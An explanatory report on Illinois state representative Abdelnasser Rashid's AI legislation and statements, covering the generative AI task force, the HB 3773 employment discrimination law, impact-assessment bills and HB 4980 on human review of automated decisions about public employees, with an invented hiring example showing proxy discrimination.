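# Abdelnasser Rashid's public statements on AI, civil rights and algorithmic bias

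## Who is Abdelnasser Rashid, and what does his record on AI consist of?

Abdelnasser Rashid, born in Chicago in 1989, is a Democratic member of the Illinois House of Representatives. Since January 2023 he has represented the 21st District, which covers parts of Chicago's southwest side and nearby western and southwestern suburbs. He is the first Palestinian American to sit in the Illinois General Assembly. According to an earlier version of his official biography, Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Abdelnasser Rashid*, he had been deputy chief of staff to Cook County clerk David Orr, field director of Jesús "Chuy" García's campaign for mayor of Chicago, and deputy state director for Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign. He narrowly lost races for the Cook County Board in 2018 and a county tax board in 2020. In 2022 he beat a sitting representative in the Democratic primary and then won the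 general election with 65.2 percent of the vote, as the Riverside-Brookfield Landmark reported. He won again in 2024. His result in November 2026 is unconfirmed. Democrats enlarged their majorities in both chambers that month, according to CBS News' *Illinois Democrats sweep statewide races, expand already-historic supermajorities in House and Senate* (2026). The caucus website still listed Rashid as a member in late November, but the current term runs until January 2027, so the listing does not show whether he will return.

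AI was a later addition to Rashid's official profile. His earlier biography lists his priorities as property tax relief, affordable housing, environmental protection and consumer protection. The current one, Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Abdelnasser Rashid*, adds "responsible technology governance", though the achievement it features most prominently is still a law phasing out "forever chemicals" from consumer products. Discrimination is one of several subjects in his work on AI. He has filed bills on election deepfakes, chatbots, college teaching, pricing and state contracts, and many of them have little to do with civil rights.

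### The task force

On February 17, 2023, five weeks after taking office, Rashid filed HB 3563. The bill required the state's Department of Innovation and Technology to set up a Generative AI and Natural Language Processing Task Force, which would investigate both technologies and report to the governor and the legislature. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound; natural language processing is the use of computers to handle human language.

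The reasons Rashid gave for the bill at the time were mostly about crime and deception. After it passed both chambers, Illinois House Democrats quoted him warning of "consumer scams, access to sensitive information, and disinformation", and of a "regulatory gap" that states were starting to fill. He did not mention bias in those remarks, but the bill as he originally filed it, Illinois General Assembly's *HB3563* (2023), lists "protecting civil rights and civil liberties" as the fifth of the task force's eight duties.

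The final law, Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0451*, kept that duty alongside six others:

- recommending laws to protect consumer information
- writing model policies for schools
- assessing how generative AI could improve public services
- assessing its effects on employment
- assessing the challenges it poses for cybersecurity
- taking up other topics that members or the public might raise

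Rashid's draft referred to civil rights "as it relates to AI", while the law uses the phrase "generative artificial intelligence". A strict reading of that phrase could leave out much of the software that employers use to screen people, since a program can score job applicants without generating anything. The task force read its job more broadly, and the report it released in January 2025 covered discrimination in hiring.

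The law gave the task force 22 seats. Party leaders in the two chambers were to fill four, and the appointees of the House Speaker and the Senate President were to co-chair it. Six seats went to state officials or their delegates, including the attorney general and the heads of the education and technology agencies. The governor was to fill the other twelve with two people from each of six groups: teachers, principals, cybersecurity experts, AI experts, business associations and labor associations. Senator Robert Peters' *Peters aims to create Generative AI and Natural Language Processing Task Force* gives the size as 20, which was correct for the bill as filed, before Senate amendments added the attorney general and the state's chief information security officer. Unlike business and labor, civil rights organizations had no guaranteed seats, but they could speak at the five public meetings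 that the law required in Chicago, Springfield and three other parts of the state.

The House passed the bill 109–0 in March 2023, the Senate passed an amended version 54–0 in May, and the House accepted the amendments 113–0 a week later, according to Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3563* (2023). The governor signed it on August 4. Less than two weeks later, House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch made Rashid co-chair of the task force, according to Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Rashid Appointed Co-Chair of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Task Force* (2023). Peters, a Chicago Democrat who had sponsored the bill in the Senate, became the other co-chair. The votes show that legislators of both parties wanted the subject studied, but they are weak evidence of support for regulation because the law placed no duty on any company.

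### The package of February 2024

In February 2024, ten months before the task force's report was due, Rashid announced nine AI bills. "We cannot take a wait and see approach," he said in the announcement by Illinois House Democrats. The dangers he named there were political deepfakes and sexual abuse imagery of children. He also said he wanted Illinois to be "the safest state for AI".

None of the nine bills became law, and all of them lapsed when the two-year legislative term ended on January 7, 2025. Eight had missed a deadline in April 2024, which sent them back to the House Rules Committee, where members decide which bills advance. The ninth had never left that committee. The official histories record no committee vote on any of the bills, and Rashid is the only sponsor of eight of the nine.

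The exception was HB 4644, on election deepfakes, which had 36 sponsors including Rashid. Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Rashid Takes a Stand Against Dangerous Political Deepfakes with New Legislation* (2024) supported the bill by citing a January 2024 robocall to New Hampshire voters that used a faked version of President Biden's voice. The caucus described HB 4644 as requiring political messages to disclose their use of AI. The synopsis in Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 4644* (2024) describes a narrow measure closer to a ban. It would have applied to people who, within 90 days of an election, distributed media that they knew to be false, intending both to damage a candidate and to change votes by deceiving voters. The damage and the deception also had to be reasonably likely. The two accounts may be compatible if the bill's exceptions, which the synopsis mentions but does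 not list, covered labelled media.

Two of Rashid's other bills failed while the legislature acted on the same subjects through other members' bills. HB 4837 would have extended the law on child sexual abuse material to images made with AI. It never reached a subject committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 4837* (2024). Rep. Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz sponsored Attorney General Kwame Raoul's bill on the same subject, HB 4623, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul's Legislation Regarding Child Pornography and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. HB 4623 became law in August 2024, according to Plural Policy's *HB 4623* (2024).

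AI therapy followed a similar path, except that the later law was stricter. Rashid's HB 5649 would have required licensed professionals who used AI in mental health care to tell patients and get their informed consent first, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5649* (2024). In August 2025 the governor signed a different bill, HB 1806, which bans the use of AI to provide therapy and limits it to administrative and supplementary tasks. Violations can cost up to $10,000, according to the law firm HeplerBroom's *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*. It is unclear whether Rashid's earlier bills contributed to either law.

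HB 5321 would have required a clear disclosure on AI-generated images, video and audio, and would have made developers take reasonable steps to stop later users from removing or avoiding the disclosure, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 5321* (2024).

The caucus presented HB 5399 as a way to fund AI programs at colleges and build the state's AI workforce. But the synopsis in Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 5399* (2024) mentions no money and only requires the Board of Higher Education to write a report on AI education within six months. Rashid filed two amendments, and the House took the bill up again in late April and extended its deadline three times before dropping it at the end of May. He tried again the next year with a similar bill, HB 2655, which went back to the Rules Committee in March 2025, according to Illinois General Assembly's *HB2655*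 (2025).

Three bills dealt with the state's own use of AI:

- HB 4836 was the most demanding. Under Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 4836* (2024), AI systems that state agencies ran or that the state paid for would have had to meet standards of trustworthiness, equity and transparency from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The operators would also have had to submit impact assessments, which are documented tests of what a system does and whether its results are biased.
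- HB 4705 asked each agency for an annual public report on the algorithms it used, according to Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 4705* (2024).
- HB 5228 would have made state vendors disclose any AI in their products or services. A vendor who hid it or lied about it could have lost the right to state contracts for up to two years, as Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 5228* (2024) sets out.

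The ninth bill, HB 5322, would have extended impact assessments to private companies. Its synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 5322* (2024) is the only one of the nine that names algorithmic discrimination. In the announcement, the caucus described the same assessments as a check on "efficacy, safety, and risks," without mentioning discrimination.

### Bills since 2025

Rashid's second AI law, after the one that created the task force, was HB 1859. The Cook County College Teachers Union, which represents about five thousand faculty and staff, brought him the idea out of concern about teaching. The governor signed the bill on August 15, 2025. Every course at an Illinois community college must now have a qualified human instructor, who may use AI as an aid but may not hand the course over to it. Troy Swanson, the union's legislative chair, calls Rashid the bill's "architect"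 in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, an article for the American Association of University Professors. Swanson is hardly a neutral judge, but his account of the bill's origin is first-hand. Rashid focused on what students would lose, saying in Illinois House Democrats' *Bill Protecting Higher Education Standards from AI Passes the Illinois House* (2025) that AI must not replace teachers "as mentors and guides in the classroom". He hoped to extend the rule to universities. His 2026 bill on AI in public employment, HB 4980, also requires a human in charge.

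HB 3021, the chatbot bill, has made less progress. It would make it an unlawful business practice to let a chatbot that a reasonable person might mistake for a human deal with consumers without clear notice. In a March 2025 release from Illinois House Democrats, Rashid worried that people might think they were talking to "a medical expert, financial advisor, or therapist", and Ilana Beller of the advocacy group Public Citizen praised the bill. It cleared the House Consumer Protection Committee by 6–3 that month, then missed the April deadline for a floor vote. The Rules Committee revived it in February 2026, but it missed another deadline and has been back in that committee since April 17, 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL HB3021* (2025). Another of his consumer bills, on telling shoppers when a company uses their personal data to set a price, returned to the Rules Committee three weeks earlier,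 according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5323*.

Rashid wanted to keep the task force going. In February 2025 he filed HB 3646, which would have let it meet as often as it needed to and file periodic reports instead of a single one. Two months later, Rep. Norma Hernandez took over as chief sponsor, with Rashid as chief co-sponsor, and the House passed the bill 111–0.

The Illinois Chamber of Commerce also supported the bill, though it opposed two other AI bills in the same session, one on safety audits and one on health insurers. It reasoned that a task force "that includes industry" might produce better technology bills. The Chamber was supporting industry's inclusion, which does not mean it agreed with Rashid about what the rules should be.

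In an undated release from 2025, Illinois House Democrats announced that the Senate had voted that day to extend the task force and that HB 3646 was on its way to the governor. This was almost certainly wrong. The official record in Illinois General Assembly's *HB3646* (2025) contains no Senate vote and shows the bill in the Senate's Executive Committee until June 2, 2025, when it went back to the Assignments Committee, the Senate's counterpart to House Rules. The Chamber likewise reported that the committee never called the bill.

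### Where his views are on record

Little evidence of Rashid's views on AI is readily available. It consists mostly of press releases from the House Democratic caucus, each with one or two short quotations from him inside a longer unsigned text. He has put his name to the quotations. The surrounding text may well reflect his views, but it is weaker evidence of them. The Biden robocall, for instance, appears only in that text. The task force's report is the joint product of a body on which he held one of 22 seats.

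News coverage adds a little. The Center Square's *Illinois lawmakers aim to regulate artificial intelligence* quotes him on "algorithmic discrimination that disproportionately affects marginalized communities" and on workers who lose their jobs to automation, followed by "Real people are being hurt." A search found no op-eds by him on AI. Interviews and recordings of committee hearings and floor debates may contain fuller explanations than the releases do. Bill texts and official histories are much better sources for what he proposed and what happened to it, but they seldom include his reasons.

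### The legal terms

Rashid's arguments about discrimination depend on civil rights law, which forbids discrimination based on characteristics such as race, sex, religion or disability, known as protected classes. The main state civil rights law is the Illinois Human Rights Act, which the Illinois Department of Human Rights enforces. HB 3773 amended the act in 2024 to cover employers' use of AI.

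Suppose an employer buys a program that scores job applicants. The program is an automated decision-making system, meaning software that makes, supports or replaces a human decision about a person. It counts as one even if a manager makes the final decision. The program may have no information about anyone's race and still rely on a proxy, which is data, such as a zip code, that stands in for race because the two are correlated. Suppose it passes 60% of white applicants and only 30% of Black applicants. A lawyer could argue that this is disparate impact, which means discrimination shown by a practice's unequal results, without proof of intent. The gap alone may not decide the case, since employers can try to show that the test measures something the job requires.

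The last term, federal preemption, means that federal law overrides state law. If Congress barred states from regulating AI in hiring, Illinois could no longer enforce its own rules on the subject.

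## Why does he call biased hiring software a civil rights problem?

In his public statements, Rashid gives the conclusion of an argument about hiring software and leaves most of the reasoning to others. The full argument is that employers have treated some groups worse than others, and their records reflect it. Software trained on those records learns to prefer the people employers used to prefer. Deleting race from the records may not fix this, because proxies for race, such as zip codes, remain. The software then rejects people from the same groups, which is discrimination even if nobody intended it.

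Rashid himself has said that the discrimination is happening and that the law should forbid it. When he presented the task force's findings in January 2025, he spoke of "profound changes, many of which are exacerbating existing inequities", according to Jim Talamonti of the Illinois Radio Network. He said "Real people are being hurt" about job losses as well as discrimination. The word "exacerbating" suggests that he thinks software adds to inequality that already existed, but he did not explain how. He was blunter about hiring in May 2024, when he said, "There is no excuse for allowing AI-powered systems to make discriminatory hiring decisions."

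Rashid states his position on intent most clearly in HB 5322, a bill he filed in February 2024. It defines algorithmic discrimination to include unjustified "impacts" as well as unjustified treatment, so under the bill a tool can discriminate through its results alone.

### The task force's explanation

The account of how bias gets into software comes from the Illinois task force's *Report of the Generative AI and Natural Language Processing Task Force* (2024). The report is dated December 2024, and the law required it by December 31. Rashid and Peters launched it on January 29, 2025, according to the Illinois Department of Innovation & Technology's *State Task Force Releases Landmark Report on the Effects of Generative AI* (2025).

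The first four pages of the civil rights chapter are mostly about deepfakes, and the last two deal with algorithmic bias. The task force attributed this bias to training data, which "often reflect historical and societal biases", and to the biases of the people who design and train the systems. It added that outsiders seldom know how a system reaches its decisions, which makes bias hard to find and challenge.

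This is a reasonable explanation, but neither page cites a study. They also call bias "inherent" in generative AI, which is too strong. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, commenting on the Illinois law, wrote more carefully that software "may" reproduce inequality if the historical data contain it.

The task force had working groups on schools, higher education, labor and cybersecurity, but not on civil rights. It heard from Stephen Ragan and Peter Hanna, both on the staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, at its last meeting on November 15, 2024, about six weeks before the deadline.

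*Andrade, Rashid Pass Bill Cracking Down on AI-Based Discrimination*, a May 2024 press release from State Rep. Jaime Andrade, explains in its unsigned text that some data can stand in for an applicant's race. The task force's pages on bias do not mention such proxies. In the release, Rashid says that hiring software should not consider race or zip codes. He presumably accepts the proxy argument, since it is hard to see why else he would object to zip codes.

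### A race-blind program that discriminates

An invented example illustrates the argument. A company receives 2,000 job applications, half from white people and half from Black people, and the two groups are equally qualified. A thousand of the applicants live in zip code A, and 800 of those are white. The other thousand live in zip code B, and 800 of those are Black.

The company's managers hire half of the white applicants and a quarter of the Black applicants, wherever they live. They hire 450 people from A (400 white and 50 Black) and 300 from B (100 white and 200 Black).

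The company then deletes race from these records and trains a program on what is left. In the records, 45% of applicants from A got jobs, compared with 30% from B, so the program gives applicants from A higher scores. The next year, the company has the same mix of applicants and another 750 openings. If it hires the highest scorers, everyone it hires will come from zip code A, and about 600 of them will be white and 150 Black. White applicants will then be four times as likely as Black applicants to get a job, up from twice as likely under the managers.

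However, the result depends on how the company uses the program. Suppose it hires at random within each zip code, taking 45% of the people from A and 30% of those from B. The gap then shrinks:

| How the company chooses 750 people | White people hired, out of 1,000 | Black people hired, out of 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Managers decide | 500 | 250 |
| Program decides, highest scores first | about 600 | about 150 |
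| Program decides, 45% from A and 30% from B | about 420 | about 330 |

The gap in the last row is still unfair, because the applicants are equally qualified. But it is smaller than the managers' gap, because the managers knew each applicant's race and the program has only a rough substitute for it.

The argument from historical data shows that a race-blind program can discriminate, but not that it will discriminate more than the people it replaces. Rashid's claim that AI makes existing inequities worse depends on both points, at least in hiring. The best evidence would compare how software and human recruiters treat the same applicants, with some independent measure of who is qualified. Neither Rashid's quoted remarks nor the task force's pages on bias include such a comparison.

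The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) covers a suit alleging that tools from Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, discriminate against older, minority and disabled applicants. Lawsuits can show that the concern is current, but an accusation does not establish how common the problem is.

In March 2026 Rashid also said that systems that judge workers are often wrong, according to Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Rashid-Led Bill to Protect Workers from Unchecked AI Decision-Making Passes Committee* (2026). Inaccuracy is a separate complaint from bias, because a program that made mistakes equally often about everyone would not necessarily discriminate.

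### How HB 3773 became law

The law that came out of this argument, HB 3773, was originally another member's bill. Andrade, a Chicago Democrat, filed it on February 17, 2023, the day Rashid filed his task force bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773* shows that the bill went back to the Rules Committee that March and stayed there until the end of January 2024.

Andrade's original version barred employers using "predictive data analytics" from considering race, or zip code as a proxy for race, to reject an applicant. A second part put similar limits on lenders. After some changes to the wording, the House passed the bill 106–0 on April 19, 2024, with one member voting present.

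The Senate Judiciary Committee was more divided and approved the bill 6–3 on May 8. A week later it unanimously backed an amendment from the Senate sponsor, Javier Cervantes, and the full Senate passed the amended bill 57–0 the same day.

The amendment removed the part of the bill about lenders, added a duty to notify employees, and extended the ban on proxies from race to every protected class. Most importantly, it added a rule about results. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, an employer commits a civil rights violation by using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and other employment decisions.

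In the invented example, the company could defend itself under Andrade's original bill by arguing that it used zip codes to predict success and never as a substitute for race. That defense is much weaker under the final law, because 600 white hires and 150 Black hires are an effect, whatever the company intended. The law is therefore closer than the original bill to the idea that discrimination does not require intent. It also makes the employer responsible for the software's results. The National Law Review's *Illinois Public Act 103-0804* (2026) presents the law as an answer to who is responsible when an algorithm discriminates.

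The rule on effects protects "employees", and the act's definition of that word includes applicants for apprenticeships but does not mention ordinary job applicants. Legislators surely meant to protect ordinary applicants too, since the same sentence covers recruitment and hiring, but an employer could still argue in court that the rule doesn't cover them. The rule also doesn't mention a defense for employers whose software tests something that the job requires.

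### What Rashid told the House

Rashid became a chief co-sponsor on May 16, 2024, the day after the Senate vote. Nothing in the official history suggests that he helped write the bill. His public role was to present it on Andrade's behalf on May 24, when the House had to decide whether to accept the Senate's changes.

According to the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2024), Rashid spoke briefly, telling members that the bill "prevents employment discrimination in AI systems" and asking for their support. He did not mention race, historical data or proxies. He closed by calling the bill an important step toward "responsible guardrails".

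The only questions came from Rep. Windhorst, who wanted to establish the legislature's intent. Windhorst asked whether employers could still use predictive software to find applicants who live within a certain distance of the workplace. Rashid replied that the bill was not meant to limit this. Windhorst then asked about jobs where location is essential, and Rashid said employers could consider location for those jobs too.

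The second answer is easy to defend, since a company may need someone who can reach a site within minutes. The first is harder to reconcile with the rest of the law. If the company in the example had its office in zip code A, favoring people who live nearby could produce the same gap as favoring the zip code itself. A court might treat Rashid's answers as evidence of what legislators intended, but the text of the law has no exception for distance.

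The House accepted the Senate's changes by a vote of 100 to 15. Nobody spoke against the bill, and the transcript contains no explanation for the 15 no votes. The Senate's changes are a plausible cause, since no member had voted no in April and the new version gave employers more to worry about, with its rule on results and its requirement to give notice. Some members may have had other reasons. Neither the debate nor the official history shows where business groups stood. The governor signed the bill on August 9, 2024.

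### The press release and the law

The May 2024 release described a broader law than the one the House had just passed. Its unsigned text applied the ban to credit applications as well as jobs, although the Senate had removed the credit provisions nine days earlier. It also said the bill would ban using applicants' neighborhoods, the websites they visit and their taste in music. The law names none of these, though an employer who used musical taste to choose staff could still break it if the results were discriminatory.

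Rashid's own quotation in the release is closer to the law, though still inexact. He said the bill would stop AI "from considering factors such as race or zip codes" when employers make decisions about workers. That fairly summarizes the version the House passed in April, but the final law forbids using zip codes as a proxy, which is narrower than forbidding software to consider them at all. Rashid's answers to Windhorst also assumed that employers could consider location. His summary also leaves out the rule on results, which is the more far-reaching part of the law.

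State Senator Javier Cervantes's office made a similar mistake when the governor signed the bill, telling the public that employers could not use AI to consider race or zip code. Cervantes himself described the aim more carefully: "We are okay with predictive data models". He objected to companies using them to single out workers from poorer and minority communities. Andrade said in the May release that AI could "easily circumvent" anti-discrimination measures that otherwise work. This is a good reason to put the rule into the Illinois Human Rights Act, because employers must already follow that law, and letting software make a decision should not exempt them.

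Civil rights groups have treated the subject in much the same way. Illinois House Democrats announced that the ACLU had joined the launch of the task force's report. *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, includes an essay by Charlotte Burrows on automated hiring and equal opportunity. These examples show that Rashid's framing is familiar, though they don't amount to an endorsement of his bills.

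### HB 5322 and the problem of finding out

HB 3773 gives people a right that they may find hard to use. In the example, a rejected applicant from zip code B knows only about their own rejection. Only the company can count the hires by race, and it may never have done so. The law does not require it to check. *Illinois the Latest State to Enact Legislation Regulating Employers' Use of AI*, by the employment lawyers Pearlman, Slowik and Young, contrasts the Illinois law with Colorado's law as it stood in August 2024, which required regular impact assessments and bias audits.

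Rashid had already proposed impact assessments for Illinois in HB 5322, the *Illinois Commercial Algorithmic Impact Assessments Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2024). The bill would have required both the developers of automated decision tools and the organizations using them to complete an assessment every year, starting by January 1, 2026, and after any significant update. It covered government agencies as well as companies, and applied to hiring, housing, schools, health care, lending, criminal justice and voting. Organizations with fewer than 50 employees were exempt as users of a tool, unless the tool affected at least 1,000 people a year.

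Each assessment would have described the tool's purpose, the personal data it processed, the foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination and the safeguards against them. Developers would also have had to tell their customers about a tool's known limitations and the kinds of data behind it.

The bill was weaker than this list might suggest. Companies would have assessed themselves, and the bill would not have required them to compare results for different groups or to stop using a tool that turned out to be biased. The attorney general could have demanded an assessment, but it would have stayed confidential, so a rejected applicant could not have obtained it through a public records request. The bill also covered only tools specifically built or modified to make such decisions, or to be a "controlling factor" in them, so it might well not have applied to a manager who asked an ordinary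 chatbot to rank résumés.

The task force later went considerably further, recommending independent audits before and after a system goes into use, with published results. It also wanted people to be able to challenge AI decisions and sue over the harm those decisions cause. It recommended explicitly extending civil rights laws to decisions made with AI. Illinois had already done this for employment through HB 3773, so the main gap was in fields such as housing and lending.

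HB 5322 reached the House Executive Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly, before it lapsed with the rest of Rashid's 2024 package. In February 2025, Sen. Graciela Guzmán revived the idea by filing the Illinois General Assembly's *Preventing Algorithmic Discrimination Act* (2025), which also called for yearly assessments. Rashid's next attempt to require bias checks, HB 4980, was narrower and applied to systems that government agencies use in employment decisions.

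## What does he say workers are owed when software judges them?

Rashid's main statement on this subject came on March 19, 2026, when a House committee approved HB 4980, his bill on AI in public employment. Without the bill, he said, AI could evaluate, discipline, hire and fire many workers "without any notice or recourse", according to Illinois House Democrats.

Notice means that the employer tells workers it is using software to judge them. Rashid did not specify what he meant by recourse. It could mean an explanation of the decision, a chance to appeal it, or a review by a person with the power to change it. It could also mean that a union gets to negotiate before the employer buys the software. HB 4980 provides for all of these except the explanation. Rashid's own quotation does not mention bargaining, but Tim Drea, president of the Illinois AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, stressed it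 in the release.

To see what each rule would do, suppose a county uses software to score its clerks' work and fires a clerk who gets a low score.

### The notice that employers already owe

Rashid's claim about notice was too strong, because Illinois employers already had to tell employees when they used AI in employment decisions. HB 3773, which also bans discriminatory uses of AI, made failing to do so a civil rights violation starting January 1, 2026, eleven weeks before he spoke.

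The duty covers public employers too. Illinois General Assembly's *775 ILCS 5/2-101* defines "employer" to include the state and all local governments, however few people they employ, as well as anyone with a public contract. HB 4980 would regulate largely the same employers. The Illinois State Association of Counties had published a guide to the draft notice rules, *Navigating the Future of Fair Hiring* (2026), on March 2, so county governments evidently knew about the duty.

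But the existing duty would do little for the clerk. The county must tell her that it uses AI in decisions about discipline and dismissal, perhaps only with a line in the staff handbook, but it does not have to tell her that a score contributed to her own dismissal. Rashid would therefore have been right to say that workers could lose their jobs without learning that software had played a part. HB 4980 would require the county to tell her.

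He was closer to the truth about recourse. An employer that breaks HB 3773 may have to pay damages, civil penalties and attorneys' fees, according to the law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations*. But the law would not help the clerk challenge a score that was wrong for reasons unrelated to her race, sex or any other protected class. She might still have rights under a union contract or civil service rules, so not every public worker would be "without any recourse".

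Illinois already requires employers to explain their use of AI in one situation, when they use it to analyze video interviews. Since January 2020, they have had to tell applicants about this use, explain it and get their consent, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment Update*. Employers give the explanation before the interview, so it cannot include the reasons for a rejection.

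### The proposed rules on notice

HB 3773 left the Illinois Department of Human Rights to decide when and how employers must give notice. The department published its proposal, *Notice of Proposed Amendments*, on May 15, 2026.

Employers would have had to notify job applicants in the job posting, and notify employees and their unions every year and again within 30 days of adopting a new or substantially updated system. They would also have had to include the notice in any staff handbook and post it on their premises and website.

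The rules covered any software whose output "influences or facilitates" an employment decision, so an employer could not have avoided them by leaving the final choice to a manager. The department's examples included screening résumés, analyzing facial expressions in interviews and scoring productivity for use in discipline. The rules would not have covered using AI to design a job posting.

Each notice had to give:

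- the product's name, developer and vendor
- the employment decisions it affected, and the types of jobs
- its purpose, and the kinds of personal data it processed
- a contact for questions
- the right to request a reasonable accommodation, such as an adjustment for a disability, and how to do so

The clerk would therefore have known the software's name and what kinds of data it used, but not why it gave her a low score. The county would also have had to keep records of its notices and AI use for three years, which could help someone who later suspected discrimination.

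The proposal also cleared up an ambiguity in the law. HB 3773 requires notice when an employer uses AI "for the purposes described in paragraph (1)", and paragraph (1) bans discriminatory AI. An employer could therefore argue that it owes notice only if its software discriminates. A court would probably reject this argument, because few employers would announce that their software discriminates, but the proposed rules expressly required notice either way.

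The rules are not final. On June 2, eight days before a planned public hearing, the department withdrew and postponed them, saying it needed to collaborate with other state agencies, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Postpones Proposed Regulations on AI in Employment* (2026). The law firm Seyfarth reported on June 8 that there was no new timetable and that employers' duties under the law still applied. There is no sign of a newer version, and any new version would also need approval from the legislature's Joint Committee on Administrative Rules. For now, employers must give notice without official rules on when or how to do it.

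Elliot Richardson, president and co-founder of the Small Business Advocacy Council, objected to the proposal in a June 2026 Daily Herald column, *Politicians must confront artificial intelligence*. He wrote that the rules could have a "profound impact" on small firms that rely on AI to recruit and manage staff, and he was especially worried about recruitment software with AI features. He argued that small firms need such tools to keep up and could face "unforeseen consequences" for using them. He did not estimate the cost or propose an exemption.

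Neither Rashid nor the department appears to have replied to the column. When it proposed the rules, the department had said it did not know what compliance would cost. It expected the cost to be insubstantial and the economic effect on small businesses to be neutral, but cited no studies.

Richardson has a point about recruitment software, because a shop owner may not know which features count as AI or what data they process. But the owner could ask the vendor, and the rules did not require anyone to test the software for bias. His objection also has little bearing on HB 4980, which would affect a small business only if it acted on behalf of a public body.

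### What HB 4980 would add

Rashid had filed a narrower bill, HB 3720, in February 2025. It covered only state agencies and those acting for them, and it required continuous human review and impact assessments. Its synopsis in Illinois General Assembly's *HB3720* (2025) suggests that notice was optional, because an agency had to describe its procedure for notifying people, "if any". The bill went back to the Rules Committee after six weeks. Rep. Amy Briel's HB 3567, which has the same synopsis and lists Rashid as a chief co-sponsor, returned there for the second time in March 2026, according to Illinois General Assembly's *HB3567* (2025).

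HB 4980 extends the idea to local governments and their contractors, and makes notice compulsory. The text as filed, Illinois General Assembly's *Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires "meaningful and continuing human review" when an automated decision-making system helps to run a public assistance program, harms an employee's welfare or affects an employee's legal rights. The people doing the review must:

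- understand the system's risks and limits, including its possible biases
- have training in how to use it within the law
- have the authority to change a decision, and reject any output that they cannot independently corroborate
- have enough time and resources to do the job

These conditions are meant to stop managers from approving whatever the software recommends. The clerk's manager would have to check that the data behind her score were accurate, look at other evidence such as her work, and reach an independent judgment. If nothing else supported the low score, the manager would have to reject it.

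The county would have to tell the clerk that it had used the system, no later than when it gave her the decision. It would also have to offer her an appeal and a separate review by a person, independent of the system. She and her union could see the data the system had collected about employees. But the bill does not require the county to explain the decision, and an appeal is harder to win without an explanation.

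The bill would give only employees a right to notice and appeal. If software helped a county turn down a family's application for housing aid, the bill would require human review but would not entitle the family to a notice or an appeal.

The bill also requires an impact assessment 30 days before an employer starts using a system. Someone responsible for the human review and an independent auditor must both sign it. The auditor must not have worked for or had a financial interest in the system's developers or users in the past five years. The assessment must test for disparate impact on protected classes and for problems with accessibility, privacy, job quality, security and safety.

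Employers must repeat the assessment at least every two years and before any material change to the system. The bill expressly requires an auditor's signature only on the first assessment, though Rashid presumably wanted the later ones to be independent too. Employers must publish every assessment but may redact some parts. These rules are much stricter than the confidential self-assessments in his 2024 bill, HB 5322.

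Under the bill, an employer must immediately stop using a system and remedy the problem if an assessment finds its results discriminatory, biased or inaccurate. The bill sets no threshold for inaccuracy. Any system that judges people will make some mistakes, so a strict reading could force an employer to abandon a system that makes fewer mistakes than the employer's managers do.

Before buying or using a system, the employer must notify the union and negotiate with it. The system must not lead to job losses or cuts in hours, pay or benefits. It also may not take over duties that employees perform now or would ordinarily perform in the future. Read literally, this would stop a county from using software to sort benefit applications that a clerk now sorts, even if the clerk kept her job and the software was fair and accurate. The provision protects jobs from automation, which is a different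 aim from protecting people against biased or mistaken decisions.

The state Department of Labor would enforce the law. It could order an employer to give a worker back her job and her lost pay, and the employer would owe a $5,000 penalty for each violation. Workers and unions could also sue without going to the department first. A worker who won could collect twice her lost pay, compensation for other harm, up to $500 for each violation, and attorney's fees.

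### Problems in the drafting

Much of this might not work as written, because the bill defines an automated decision-making system as software that automates, supports or replaces human decisions "without any meaningful human review". On a strict reading, a system no longer meets that definition once a qualified person reviews its output. The county could then argue that it owed the clerk no notice, appeal or impact assessment, because her manager had reviewed the score. Those duties would apply only to unreviewed systems, which the bill already forbids for decisions like hers.

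A court might avoid this result by reading the five words as a description of what the software can do on its own, or by largely ignoring them. But another clause bans automated decision-making systems outright in hiring, performance evaluation, discipline, promotion, dismissal and "other terms or conditions of employment". If the definition includes systems with human review, that clause would bar the county from using its scoring software on clerks, even if a manager carefully checks the scores. The rights to notice and appeal would then apply to very little.

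The narrow reading allows hiring software with human review but removes the other safeguards. Under the broad reading, the safeguards remain, but the software they were supposed to govern is banned. The caucus's press release has the same problem. It describes HB 4980 as requiring transparency, bias audits and human oversight for systems used in employment decisions, then lists a ban on using such systems in hiring, firing and discipline. Rashid could fix this by deleting the five words and deciding whether he wants a ban or regulation.

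The protection for workers who refuse to follow a system's output has a similar flaw. The bill lists five conditions joined by "and", so a worker would apparently have to meet all of them. She would need to have warned a supervisor who then failed to correct the output, but also to have faced a situation too urgent for correction. She would also need to have been acting together with other workers. The conditions make more sense as alternatives.

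Rashid's one amendment, Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 4980* (2026), fixed none of this. It added job candidates to the definition of "employee", which gave them the notice and appeal rights that had originally covered only people who already had jobs. It also corrected a cross-reference in the duty to stop using a faulty system.

### Support from unions, opposition from counties

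In the March release, Drea praised the bill's "enforceable bargaining rights" and its guarantee that a human being, "not a black box", would be responsible for decisions about people's livelihoods. Roberta Lynch, executive director of AFSCME Council 31, the largest union of state workers, called the bill "a strong first step".

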